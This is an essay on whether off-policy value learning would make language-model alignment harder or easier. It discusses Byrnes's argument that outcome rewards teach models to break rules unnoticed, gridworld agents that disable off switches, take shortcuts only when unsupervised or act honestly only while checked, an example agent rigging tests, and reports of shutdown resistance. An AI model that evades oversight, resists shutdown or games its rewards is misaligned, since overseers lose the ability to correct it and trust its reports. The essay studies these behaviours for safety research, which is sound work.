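| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20-button puzzle | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze (100 million steps) | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 |

The results on the puzzles and the maze fit Park's account well, since changing only the length of the backups produced large gains. The results on the cubes fit it less well, because longer backups made no difference, while splitting an imitation policy in two raised success from 0% to 27% without any learned values. Errors in the critic were therefore not the only obstacle.

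Longer backups also need a lot of data. With only a million steps of data from the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC scored zero with long backups and 17% with one-step backups. But more data did not always help SHARSA, whose score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% as the dataset grew from 100 million to a billion steps.

### Missing data as a rival explanation

A Hacker News commenter, lalaland1125, argued that Park's essay had missed a bigger problem. The number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the length of the task, so a critic needs exponentially more data to learn the value of them all. On-policy learning needs much less of this data because it samples only states the current policy is likely to reach.

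The combination lock shows that errors can accumulate even with full coverage. The 20-button puzzle also suggests that poor coverage isn't the only problem. It has at most about a million patterns of lights, and SHARSA scored 95% with only 10 million steps of data, so that much data was enough to learn a good policy. Park, Frans and colleagues also checked that the standard methods improved with more data on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons.

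That check is little evidence about eight cubes, which have vastly more possible arrangements than two. No method exceeded 36% on that task, and poor coverage may be part of the reason. Language is more like the cubes than the puzzle, because the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with their length and almost none will appear in any dataset. A critic for language models would probably face both poor coverage and accumulating errors, and longer backups reduce only the second problem.

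### Predictable scaling on a fixed task

Fu, Rybkin and Kumar (2025) report in *Scaling Laws for Value-Based RL* that value learning improves predictably with more computation, which seems at first to contradict Park. Kumar is also an author of the horizon study.

Their work concerns agents that gather their own data and store it in a replay buffer. The main quantity is the *update-to-data ratio*, σ, which is the number of training updates for each new step of experience. A higher ratio lets the agent learn more from each step but risks overfitting. Fu and colleagues calculate that in a typical simulated-robot run, the learner trains on its earliest data about 2,700 times. In language-model training, returns diminish after about four repetitions.

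They found that smaller batches and lower learning rates control the overfitting, and that the best settings follow simple power laws in σ. With those settings, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) models the data needed to reach a given score as

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)ᵅ

where D_min, α and β are constants fitted to the task and the target score. More updates therefore reduce the data needed, but never below D_min. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) adds model size to the calculation. Within a fixed budget, increasing only the number of updates required 11% more data than the best combination, and increasing only the model size required 26% more.

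The two sets of results are compatible. The scaling laws predict how much data and computation a method needs to reach an achievable score, while Park asks whether the method can reach a good score at all as tasks get longer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models stopped helping on the long-horizon robot tasks. Predictable scaling would still matter commercially, since a developer could use small runs to decide whether a large one was worth the cost.

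### Divide and conquer

Long backups shorten the chain only by a constant factor, so a task ten times as long still needs ten times as many. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, tried to escape this limit by building the value of a long route from the values of its two halves. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching goal g, and the shortest route from s takes d steps, the best possible value is γᵈ. For any intermediate state w,

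V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

because going through w can't be shorter than the shortest route. The two sides are equal when w lies on that route. A learner can therefore combine one-step values into two-step values, those into four-step values, and so on. Ten rounds of doubling cover 1,024 steps.

Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, because each combination includes the errors of both halves. If every combination made the estimated distance too short by the same amount, the total error would still grow in proportion to the length of the route. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the method helps.

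With a billion steps of data, Transitive RL succeeded in 97% of attempts at the 20-button puzzle, compared with 19% for one-step bootstrapping and 47% for learning from complete recorded routes. On the 24-button puzzle, the figures were 51%, 13% and 37%. In the maze, Transitive RL and learning from complete routes both reached 79%, compared with 3% for one-step bootstrapping. Transitive RL also matched the best n-step method on each task without anyone having to choose n. The researchers left out the eight-cube task because no method without a hierarchy made real progress on it.

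*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) aims to repair two weaknesses in the method. One is that the method treats every recorded move as repeatable at will, so it overvalues actions whose good outcomes depend on luck. In the paper's example, an action leads with equal chance to a place one step from the goal or to a ten-step corridor. With γ = 0.99, the action's true value is 0.938, but the method converges to 0.980, the value it would have if it always led to the place near the goal. More data does not correct this error. A language-model agent trained this way might treat a command that often fails as if it always worked.

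Transitive RL also updates values only for pairs of states that occur in the same record. In the earlier log of repair sessions, no session contains both the vague complaint and the correct change, so that pair would never get a target. GTRL addresses both weaknesses by adding back a one-step bootstrapped target to the divide-and-conquer one. It achieved the highest average success rate across 19 OGBench tasks.

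*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) instead changed the order of learning. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded route at its midpoint and learns the values of short pieces before those of the longer pieces built from them. It takes no maximum over possible midpoints. On the five hardest OGBench tasks, it raised the best average score from 55 to 64.

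DCRL's splitting learns only how long the recorded routes took. To find shorter routes that combine several records, it still uses ordinary n-step backups, which must chain over the length of the task. Removing either the splitting or the backups made the results worse. So far, divide and conquer has shortened the chain within a record more successfully than between records. The methods also apply only to reaching a specified state, and *Transitive RL* leaves open whether they can handle general rewards, such as a grader's score for a piece of work.

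### What shorter chains would mean for language models

The most successful methods so far reduce how many times one estimate feeds into another. Developers of language models can do this partly by defining larger actions. An agent that issues 100 commands of 1,000 tokens each needs 100,000 backups if each token is an action, but only 100 if each command is. With no discounting and ε = 0.01, the worst-case error falls from 1,000 to 1. A task of 100 commands would also be near the limit Park suggested for current Q-learning.

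Shorter chains of backups join fewer records. In the repair example, one-step backups joined two sessions and gave the move from the complaint to the faulty function a value of 0.9. A two-step backup from the complaint stays within its own session, where the wrong change came next, and gives the move a value of 0. The learner can still combine records where one backup ends and the next begins, but between those points its estimates reflect what the old policy did.

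If value learning reaches language models in this form, the resulting behaviour may therefore stay closer to the recorded data than we would expect from textbook Q-learning. SHARSA stays closer still, because its critic can choose only among subgoals that an imitation policy proposes. Some researchers are also interested in short horizons as a safety measure, so work on performance and safety may lead to some of the same designs. That overlap could disappear if someone finds a way to chain values reliably over long tasks.

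## The case that it would make alignment harder

If someone finds a way to chain value estimates reliably over long tasks, a model trained that way would choose actions for the reward it predicted they would bring. People worried about such systems before large language models existed.

### Bostrom's fixed goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a learner that gradually builds an evaluation function, which assigns values to states (V), to actions in states (Q), or to whole policies. His example was a backgammon program that gets better at judging positions.

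Bostrom argued that a reinforcement learning agent gains no new goals as it learns. It only gets better at estimating how useful each state or action is for obtaining reward. Insofar as it has a final goal, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". The reward signal comes from outside the agent, so an agent with a good enough model of the world would discover that it could take over the signal instead of doing the task. Bostrom called this wireheading. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 20*, he considered reinforcement learning as one of several ways to give an AI human values and thought it looked unpromising.

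Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, calls Bostrom's claim "nonsense" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), because in most modern methods reward only controls the size of each weight update. Bostrom's description fits Q-learning better than it fits GRPO, since a Q-learning policy picks actions by their estimated future reward. But those estimates can be wrong about actions that nobody has tried. If the agent's records contain no case of tampering, it would tamper with the reward signal only if its network predicted from other experience that doing so would lead to high reward.

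A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* defends Bostrom by saying he meant a system that keeps learning as it acts and maximizes long-term consequences. Off-policy training with a growing replay buffer could produce such a system. Offline training is further from it, because the learner never gets to try tampering with its reward. The commenter adds that if an AI would be misaligned even when training worked perfectly, we shouldn't expect flaws in the training to make it aligned.

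### DQN and AlphaZero

A narrower claim from the same debate doesn't require the agent to have reward as its goal. One participant pointed out that DQN and AlphaZero, the famous systems of the mid-2010s, each contained a part that searched for actions maximizing a learned objective. DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, learned Q-values from a replay buffer and chose the joystick move with the highest one. AlphaZero explored many continuations of a board game, scored the resulting positions with a learned value network, and picked the move that came out best. A network trained with REINFORCE has no built-in part like this.

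Search can visibly change behaviour. Go programs that combined search with learned heuristics would give up territory when they were ahead, because their reward counted only winning, not the margin. A commenter on Turner's post expected future AI systems to use the same combination, and thought that most of the danger would come from it. Turner replied that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search, so most of its strength came from what the network had learned.

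The claim applies only partly to language models. DQN's search was a single comparison among at most 18 moves. A language model that always outputs its most probable token already makes a similar comparison, so training its logits as Q-values, as ReVal does, adds no new search step. It makes the numbers being compared estimates of future reward. AlphaZero searched much deeper, but it had the exact rules of the game and could simulate the result of any move. A coding agent has no such simulator for a company's servers or a user's reaction.

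The closest equivalent would be a language model that proposes several commands and a critic that picks the one with the highest value, much as SHARSA's critic picks among subgoals. Reasoning models already compare plans in their written reasoning, but the critic would impose a fixed rule for choosing among them. If the critic overrated a harmful command, proposing more candidates would make the system more likely to find that command and carry it out.

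### Byrnes on imitation and consequences

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a more general argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He begins by asking why an AI's outputs ever add up to a skilful plan, since random outputs almost never would. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he says only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who had the skill, or some process selects its actions for their results. He calls the second consequentialism.

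Pretraining is an unusually direct form of imitation because it turns observations straight into behaviour. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. People imitate more selectively. They may try skateboarding after seeing someone they admire take it up, but seeing someone they despise do it will put them off. Byrnes thinks that a model that imitates human behaviour also picks up human-like desires and habits, along with ordinary decency. People who behave well in internet text don't usually turn on others when circumstances change, so a model that imitates them mostly doesn't either.

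Byrnes contrasts this with a learner that has no social instincts and watches Ahmed queue for ice cream. The learner finds out that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but it has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream. It can use facts about Ahmed's wishes for or against him. In Byrnes's terms, it has learned only "is" and no "ought", and its wants have to come from the reward. He concludes that such a system would by default treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

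The same contrast applies to a training log. Suppose an engineer in one session asks permission to delete a directory, deletes it, and runs the tests, which pass and earn a reward of 1. A model trained to imitate the session becomes more likely to ask. Q-learning with γ at 0.9 gives asking a value of 0.81. If someone in another session deletes the same directory without asking and gets the same result, deleting is worth 0.9, so the learned policy doesn't ask. With γ at 1, the two would have equal value, and nothing in the reward would favour asking.

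A developer could reward a model for asking permission, or penalize it for deleting without permission. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that no grader catches every violation, so the rewards fit "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules." He doesn't expect a model to learn the second rule just because it is simpler. The value function of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue, and he thinks a more capable learner could learn a similar exception for rule-breaking that nobody will notice.

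### What each stage of training selects for

Byrnes doesn't think reinforcement learning had replaced imitation in the language models of 2025. To show why, he guessed the chance that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof. The last column of the table below converts his guesses into bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage completed | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
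| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies 95% of the selection. Byrnes says 99%, but the numbers are invented, so the difference hardly matters. Speaking later to the podcast host Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he estimated that training on checkable rewards contributes about ten bits. He based this on a paper which found that a model without that training usually reaches the same answers if it gets a thousand tries.

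Even a small number of bits can change a model's behaviour a lot. The last two stages in the table together make a correct proof 300 times as likely. If the pretrained model cheats in some way once in 300 attempts, the same amount of selection could make that cheating its usual behaviour.

The effect on alignment therefore depends on what those few bits select for. Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: decent behaviour that stays decent, decent behaviour that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as incoherence or bad temper. Pretraining leaves much more of the first kind than the second. Human feedback removes most of the third. Raters can't tell the first two apart, so both grow and their ratio stays the same. Checkable rewards select for success by any available means, and Byrnes expects this to increase the second kind and reduce the other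 two.

His evidence for that last step is thin. He offers his general argument and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models. He accepts that some of this came from faulty training tasks in which cheating worked, and he told Liron that the labs had since worked out how to limit the damage. This doesn't reassure him much, because developers can easily train away obvious lies, and a model only waiting for an opportunity would look well behaved in the meantime. That also makes the claim hard to test by watching what models do.

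### Today's models, brain-like systems and the case in between

Byrnes's confident predictions are about a different kind of system, which he calls brain-like AGI and expects someone to build eventually. It would be an actor–critic learner that plans with a model of the world and keeps learning from its own experience. Because it would not learn by imitating people, it would have no inherited decency to preserve, and he expects it to be ruthless unless researchers invent a new kind of reward. He is much less worried about the language models of 2025, and finds it implausible that they are secretly scheming behind their niceness. He extends his argument to future language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

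A pretrained model given off-policy value learning falls between these cases, and applying the argument to it is an inference. The claim that there was never any decency to begin with does not apply, because the actor would start as an imitator of human text. The critic would probably start as a language model too, so it would also have learned from human writing which situations are alike.

The point about Ahmed also applies here, at least to the critic, which learns what followed each recorded action, not what a decent person would do. On-policy training also rewards results, but it works on the model's own attempts, which begin as imitations of people. Off-policy training can reinforce a step that the model would almost never have taken, and with bootstrapping it can favour a sequence of steps that nobody took.

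Off-policy methods would also weaken two of the restraints that Byrnes identifies. One is how little information feedback provides. He argues that checkable rewards change a model's weights relatively little because a whole attempt yields roughly one bit of information, while pretraining supplies far more. Reusing answers extracts more of the information they already contain, and a method that accepts data from any source can also learn from attempts that other systems have already made. OAPL matched DeepCoder with less than a third of the generated answers, which suggests that the saving could be large. Developers could use it to make training cheaper or to select much more for results.

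The other restraint is a short horizon. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that current training limits long-term power-seeking because it gives a model little reward for setting things up to its later advantage. A value function for long tasks is meant to give credit for such preparation. A critic that correctly assigned high value to taking backups early in a project could also, in principle, assign high value to gaining access to accounts that might be useful later.

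Byrnes is less worried about goal misgeneralization in a brain-like system than many researchers are about it in language models, because his system keeps learning and the reward corrects its value function soon after each mistake. Apart from situations that the system deliberately avoids, he sees a serious problem only with actions that nobody can reverse, such as copying itself out of the lab. A language model that learned from a fixed dataset and then stopped learning would get no such corrections, so errors in its values would matter in ordinary situations too.

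### Whether an imitative start is enough

One objection is that a pretrained model starts as an imitator, and a KL penalty can keep it close to its original behavior. Under the policy that best balances reward against that penalty, two answers with the same reward keep their original proportions. Suppose a pretrained repair agent fixes a bug honestly in 1% of attempts and rigs the tests in one in a million, and both earn a reward of 1. After training, honest fixes are still 10,000 times as common as rigged tests.

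If the agent can't fix the bug honestly, only rigging the tests earns the reward. With β at 0.05, rigging gains the 485-million-fold advantage calculated earlier, and at the optimum the agent rigs the tests in 99.8% of its attempts at that bug. The penalty therefore preserves honest behaviour mainly where honest behaviour can earn the reward.

An on-policy learner might never reach that optimum, because it would find the cheat only about once in a million attempts. An off-policy learner could learn the cheat from a single session in someone else's log. The rarity of bad behaviour in the original model therefore gives less protection when the training data comes from elsewhere.

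Byrnes agrees that the penalty helps today's models. He describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as "a gentle thumb on the scale" that favours some pretrained behaviour. If developers optimise too hard against a learned reward, the model starts to print nonsense such as "bean bean bean", which is harmless but useless, so they have a strong incentive to limit the optimisation. He thinks this incentive reverses once reinforcement learning becomes the main source of a model's ability, because a tight penalty would then limit the improvement developers want.

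Some developers have already given up the anchor for the sake of performance. ReVal's larger model stopped improving until the researchers let its reference point move, and some recent recipes for training agents leave the penalty out. These cases don't show that the models behaved worse as a result.

Byrnes's broader reply is that greater capability needs more selection on results, whether it comes from language models or another kind of AI. He argues that if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and developers will turn to another kind of AI that can. Language models could get that far only if results shaped much more of what they do. He expects the first outcome.

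He illustrates this with millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and left to develop new sciences, as humanity did. The models would need a way to decide which of their ideas to keep and train on. If they chose without regard to what works, errors would build up and the models would get worse. If they chose based on what works, selection for results would shape more and more of their behaviour, and the influence of pretraining would fade.

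A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doubts that a model's character has to fade. Developers could keep training that character throughout reinforcement learning, and the model might interpret new experience in light of the values it already had, as people do. The commenter thinks this would more likely than not produce AIs that pursue results without being ruthless, as good scientists and entrepreneurs can, but is less confident about superintelligence.

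Dilution alone is a weak objection to this proposal, because if a tenth of all training concerned character, it would still be a tenth after a thousand years. Byrnes's argument about graders is a stronger objection. Character training also needs a judge of the model's conduct, and if that judge misses well-hidden violations, the extra training may teach the model to hide them. The disagreement is then about whether a model that starts out decent would learn from such a judge to be good or only to look good.

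## The case that it would make alignment easier

Off-policy methods could make a model safer in some ways. A model that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot try out ways to cheat during training, and Q-learning can produce an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruption. A critic might also give developers one place to inspect or change a system's goals.

### Learning without trial and error

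In the 2024 debate over Turner's post, one participant argued that the alignment community should have worried less about whether reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and more about whether a system learns offline or online, from its own attempts as it makes them. Online learning is less stable, and the participant blamed it for most of the well-known cases of reward hacking, such as the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Offline learning seemed surprisingly robust to mistakes in the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues found that it can produce good, safe behaviour even when the rewards are zero everywhere or have the wrong sign.

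An online learner that finds a cheat by chance is rewarded for it and then repeats it. An offline learner can't try the cheat during training, and pessimistic training methods lower the estimated value of actions that its log doesn't cover. Suppose nobody deleted the tests in any session in the repair agent's log. The critic estimates the value of an honest repair at 0.6. It estimates the value of deleting the tests at 0.9, because other deletions in the log did no harm. If the training method subtracts 0.5 from the value of any action that the log doesn't cover, deleting the tests falls to 0.4 and the agent repairs the code.

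The same subtraction would also discourage the agent from trying a new and better way to repair the code. Another participant in the debate raised this objection, arguing that the learner won't see something new as an opportunity if the data contains no attempts at it. Developers want AI that can do new things, so they would build their most capable systems some other way, and the safety of offline learning would not carry over to those systems.

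The participants then discussed how far an offline learner can go beyond its data. One mentioned Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learned to hop continuously from recorded attempts, many of which ended in a fall. The objector called this a slight extension of the data and expected future AI to bring changes at least as large as the industrial revolution.

SHARSA's success on the 20-button puzzle suggests that offline learning can go further than that. But its training data already covered the individual button presses, so SHARSA only had to find the right sequence. An agent with this ability can also combine familiar steps into a new way of cheating.

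The argument also doesn't apply to off-policy learning in general. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, on small grid-based safety tests. A2C is an on-policy actor–critic method, and Rainbow is an off-policy descendant of DQN that stores its own attempts in a replay buffer. In a simplified boat race, each agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile in the right direction. Both learned to step back and forth on one tile instead of going round the track. A replay buffer doesn't prevent an agent from finding such exploits by trial and error if the agent keeps adding new attempts to it.

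Developers could compromise by collecting data in a few large rounds, as in the OAPL programming experiments. They could then inspect each round and remove the cheats before training on it. This would catch only the cheats that somebody recognised.

### Indifference to interruption

An agent that earns rewards by finishing tasks has a reason to avoid anyone who might stop it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in. A robot could also learn to disable its off switch.

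Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presented this as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that doesn't resist correction. Newspapers described the work as a "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) call that description misleading because anyone can install a button, and the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

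Suppose an agent can take a short route worth 0.9 or a long one worth 0.7. Half the time that it takes the short route, an operator overrides its next move and makes it stop, leaving it with nothing. There is no discounting. The average return from the short route is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

which is less than 0.7. A policy gradient method learns from these averages. If the agent has been taking each route half the time, its average return is 0.575. The short route has an advantage of −0.125 and the long one +0.125, so training moves the agent towards the long route and away from the operator.

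Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, also values the short route at 0.45, because its target uses the value of the next action taken, which was to continue in half the sessions and to stop in the other half.

Q-learning keeps a separate value for each of the two moves available on the short route. Continuing is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 0. The target for choosing the route uses the higher value, so the route is still worth 0.9 no matter how often the operator stops the agent. The agent therefore keeps taking the short route, and the operator can keep stopping it.

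Safe interruptibility depends on the learning target, and an on-policy method can use a target similar to Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa, a modified version of Sarsa, calculates its target from an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, even if the operator imposed a different one. They proved that both Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions, but left open whether policy search methods, which include policy gradients, could easily be made safely interruptible too.

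Importance weights could in principle correct for the overrides. If the agent's own policy would always continue, but overrides stop it half the time, each uninterrupted session gets a weight of 2 and each interrupted session a weight of 0. The weighted average return is then 0.9. However, the log would have to record the probability of an override, and the caps on weights that keep training stable would interfere with the correction. With weights capped at 1.2, the average is 0.54, and the agent again prefers the long route.

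### Conditions for the result

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. If the operator always stops the agent at the same place, the agent never finds out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail some of the time, at a rate that gradually falls to zero. In one of their schedules, the button works with probability 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster schedules may work in practice.

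A language-model agent would not meet these assumptions exactly. Its transcripts almost never repeat, and it can't undo some actions, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file. Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealized agent in a much broader class of environments, but no computer could run that agent.

The interruption must also replace the agent's action. Suppose the operator instead cuts the power when the agent enters the short route, and the session ends with a return of 0. Q-learning then has no later action to compare, so the zero counts toward the value of entering the route. That value is now 0.45, and Q-learning chooses the long route too. Leike and colleagues point out more generally that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent that expects positive rewards can do better by preventing it.

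*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown controls that work at the system level, outside the agent's reasoning. Such controls are harder for an agent to tamper with, but training software could easily record the stopped session as a failure with a reward of 0. To keep Q-learning indifferent to being stopped, developers would have to record the stop as if the model had issued that command itself. They would also need uninterrupted sessions from similar points, so that the critic could learn the value of continuing.

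Even an agent that meets all the conditions is only indifferent to being switched off. It has no reason to protect its off switch, and might break it by accident if the switch were in its way. It also wouldn't prepare for a shutdown that it knew was coming. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it to leave its work in good order first, and getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

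### Tests with off switches and whisky

Leike and colleagues tested the theory in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step. The shorter path crossed a tile where, half the time, an interruption held the agent in place until the episode ended. A button on a longer path disabled the interruption. As the theory predicted, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow ignored it. Rainbow's result required a small change to the software so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one it had proposed.

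A second test showed a drawback of this indifference. The agent could drink whisky on its way to a pile of gold. The whisky gave it 5 points but made most of its later moves random. Rainbow learned to drink it because Q-learning computes an action's value by assuming that the agent will follow the best policy afterward, even if the whisky prevents the agent from doing so. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's target learned to avoid the whisky.

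Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't explain these results. They compared Q-learning with two forms of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Ordinary Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, while "virtual" Sarsa samples one from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does. The evolution strategy tries variants of a whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward.

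Langlois and Everitt also tested oversight. The agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Honest work earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

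| Method | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? | Behaviour in the oversight test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw in both places |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses reality and exploits the flaw, but works honestly in the simulation |

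The evolution strategy had learned to look honest when the supervisor was checking, while Q-learning kept getting caught. Langlois and Everitt say this arguably makes Q-learning preferable, despite its low reward, because getting caught shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty. This is encouraging given Byrnes's worry that training on results will teach models to hide their violations.

The agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored every change to their actions, whether helpful or harmful. A coding agent with this property might keep issuing commands that a security filter always blocks. Designers can avoid some of these problems by logging the action the agent intended, so that Q-learning treats the change as part of the environment and learns to allow for it. They would then have to decide which interventions the agent should learn about.

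Supervision through rewards gives no such protection. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, the agent lost 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut if a supervisor was present and nothing otherwise, and it could see whether the supervisor was there. Rainbow and A2C both learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Most oversight of language models in training works through a grader's score, so Q-learning would probably respond to it the same way.

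The indifference also depends on short backups. Leike and colleagues turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step targets because these make it behave partly like an on-policy method. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. In the route example, a two-step backup includes the zero that followed each override, so it values the short route at 0.45. Long backups helped value learning on long tasks, but they would bring back the incentive to avoid interruption, so a developer might have to choose between a critic that works over long tasks and one that is indifferent to interruption.

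The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which stops Adam from braking and lets both cars go faster. This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safely interruptible on its own. If the cars can detect interruptions, leaving the affected experiences out of the training data solves the problem.

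Today's language models sometimes resist interruption. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that experiments have elicited shutdown resistance in models from several companies. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cites an earlier finding that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. These results fit the idea that on-policy training teaches models to avoid interruption, but they could also have learned this from human writing. Q-learning would at most avoid adding to this tendency, and would not remove what a model had learned in pretraining.

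### One place to set what a system wants

Byrnes expects a brain-like actor–critic system to be ruthless by default. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a 2023 essay that its author considers consistent with Byrnes's theories, suggests that the same design could also make alignment easier. If a critic governs what a system pursues, developers could align the system by changing the critic, which should be simpler than understanding the rest of the network.

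The essay starts from research on animals. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system learns to respond to the light and stops responding to the food, which is no longer a surprise. The author suggests that human preferences work in much the same way, even for abstract things such as freedom, but acknowledges there is no direct evidence for this in complex or abstract thought.

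The proposal is to train an AI until it understands the world well, while people still control it. Developers would prompt it to think about something like helping humans get what they want, then press a "set value to max" button. This would strengthen the connections to the critic from the concepts active in the network at that moment. The system would plan towards those concepts and gradually form habits that served them. The author prefers this to rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the system has learned from it.

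The essay lists several problems that would remain. Developers would have to decide what they really wanted, find or evoke the right concepts in the network, and keep the system's values from shifting later. The system would also be highly agentic, which the author calls "a terrible idea" but expects to happen anyway.

A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* objected that a critic can respond strongly to something the whole system doesn't want. Heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet most people don't want to take it. The commenter argued that the actor stores this preference, which comes from all of a person's experience, so someone who examined only the reward circuitry would conclude that the person valued heroin.

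The author replied that the critic also influences a person's decision not to take heroin, because it assigns a very low value to the addiction that the person foresees. The actor's habits also come from past training by the critic, so the critic determines behavior except where those habits generalize incorrectly. But those errors matter for safety, because if developers changed the critic, the old habits would remain until further training replaced them.

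Another commenter doubted that a critic could safely value abstract ideas, since a system that can reward itself by thinking about freedom can easily wirehead. The author answered that a capable critic would learn which thoughts lead to real rewards, as people learn that daydreaming about food doesn't relieve hunger. But this answer relies on real rewards to correct the critic, and those rewards would also correct a value that developers had set by hand.

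Suppose developers raise the critic's value for asking permission to 1, but asking leads to an average return of only 0.2. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the two, the value falls to about 0.3 after 20 updates. Developers could freeze the critic, but then it would stop learning about new situations. They could instead reward asking for permission, but they would need a grader that reliably recognized when the model should have asked.

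The control a critic offers also depends on the training method. PPO uses its critic only during training, so changing the critic afterwards would not affect the model's behaviour. ReVal has no separate critic to change. The proposal best fits a system whose critic still chooses among the actor's suggestions after training, as SHARSA's does. Developers could then change the system's choices immediately by editing the critic, but they would first need to know what its values represented.

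## The case that it would change little

A third possibility is that off-policy methods would leave alignment much as it is. How a model turns out would depend on the reward, the data and the amount of training, and hardly at all on whether Q-learning or a policy gradient turned them into updates. Part of the argument concerns how reward changes a network. The other part is mathematical, and shows that the two kinds of method are much more similar under a KL penalty than they appear.

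### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's objection to Bostrom implies that reward can shape a network without becoming its goal. If a repair session earns a reward of 2 instead of 1, REINFORCE makes the update twice as large and changes nothing else. The network never receives the reward as an input, and the update doesn't require it to represent reward. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the successful actions, which might be a habit of reading error messages carefully.

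In the 2024 debate over Turner's post, another participant extended the point to most of the field. Many methods, from the 1992 paper on REINFORCE to the formulas in a well-known course by DeepMind's David Silver, use an update of the form

Δθ ∝ X · ∇ log π(a | s)

where X can be the return, Q, the advantage or the *temporal-difference error*, δ = r + γV(s') − V(s). This error measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic had predicted. The participant added that the core of successful methods had changed little in three decades, and cited a finding from the AI company Cohere that plain REINFORCE outperformed PPO for RLHF.

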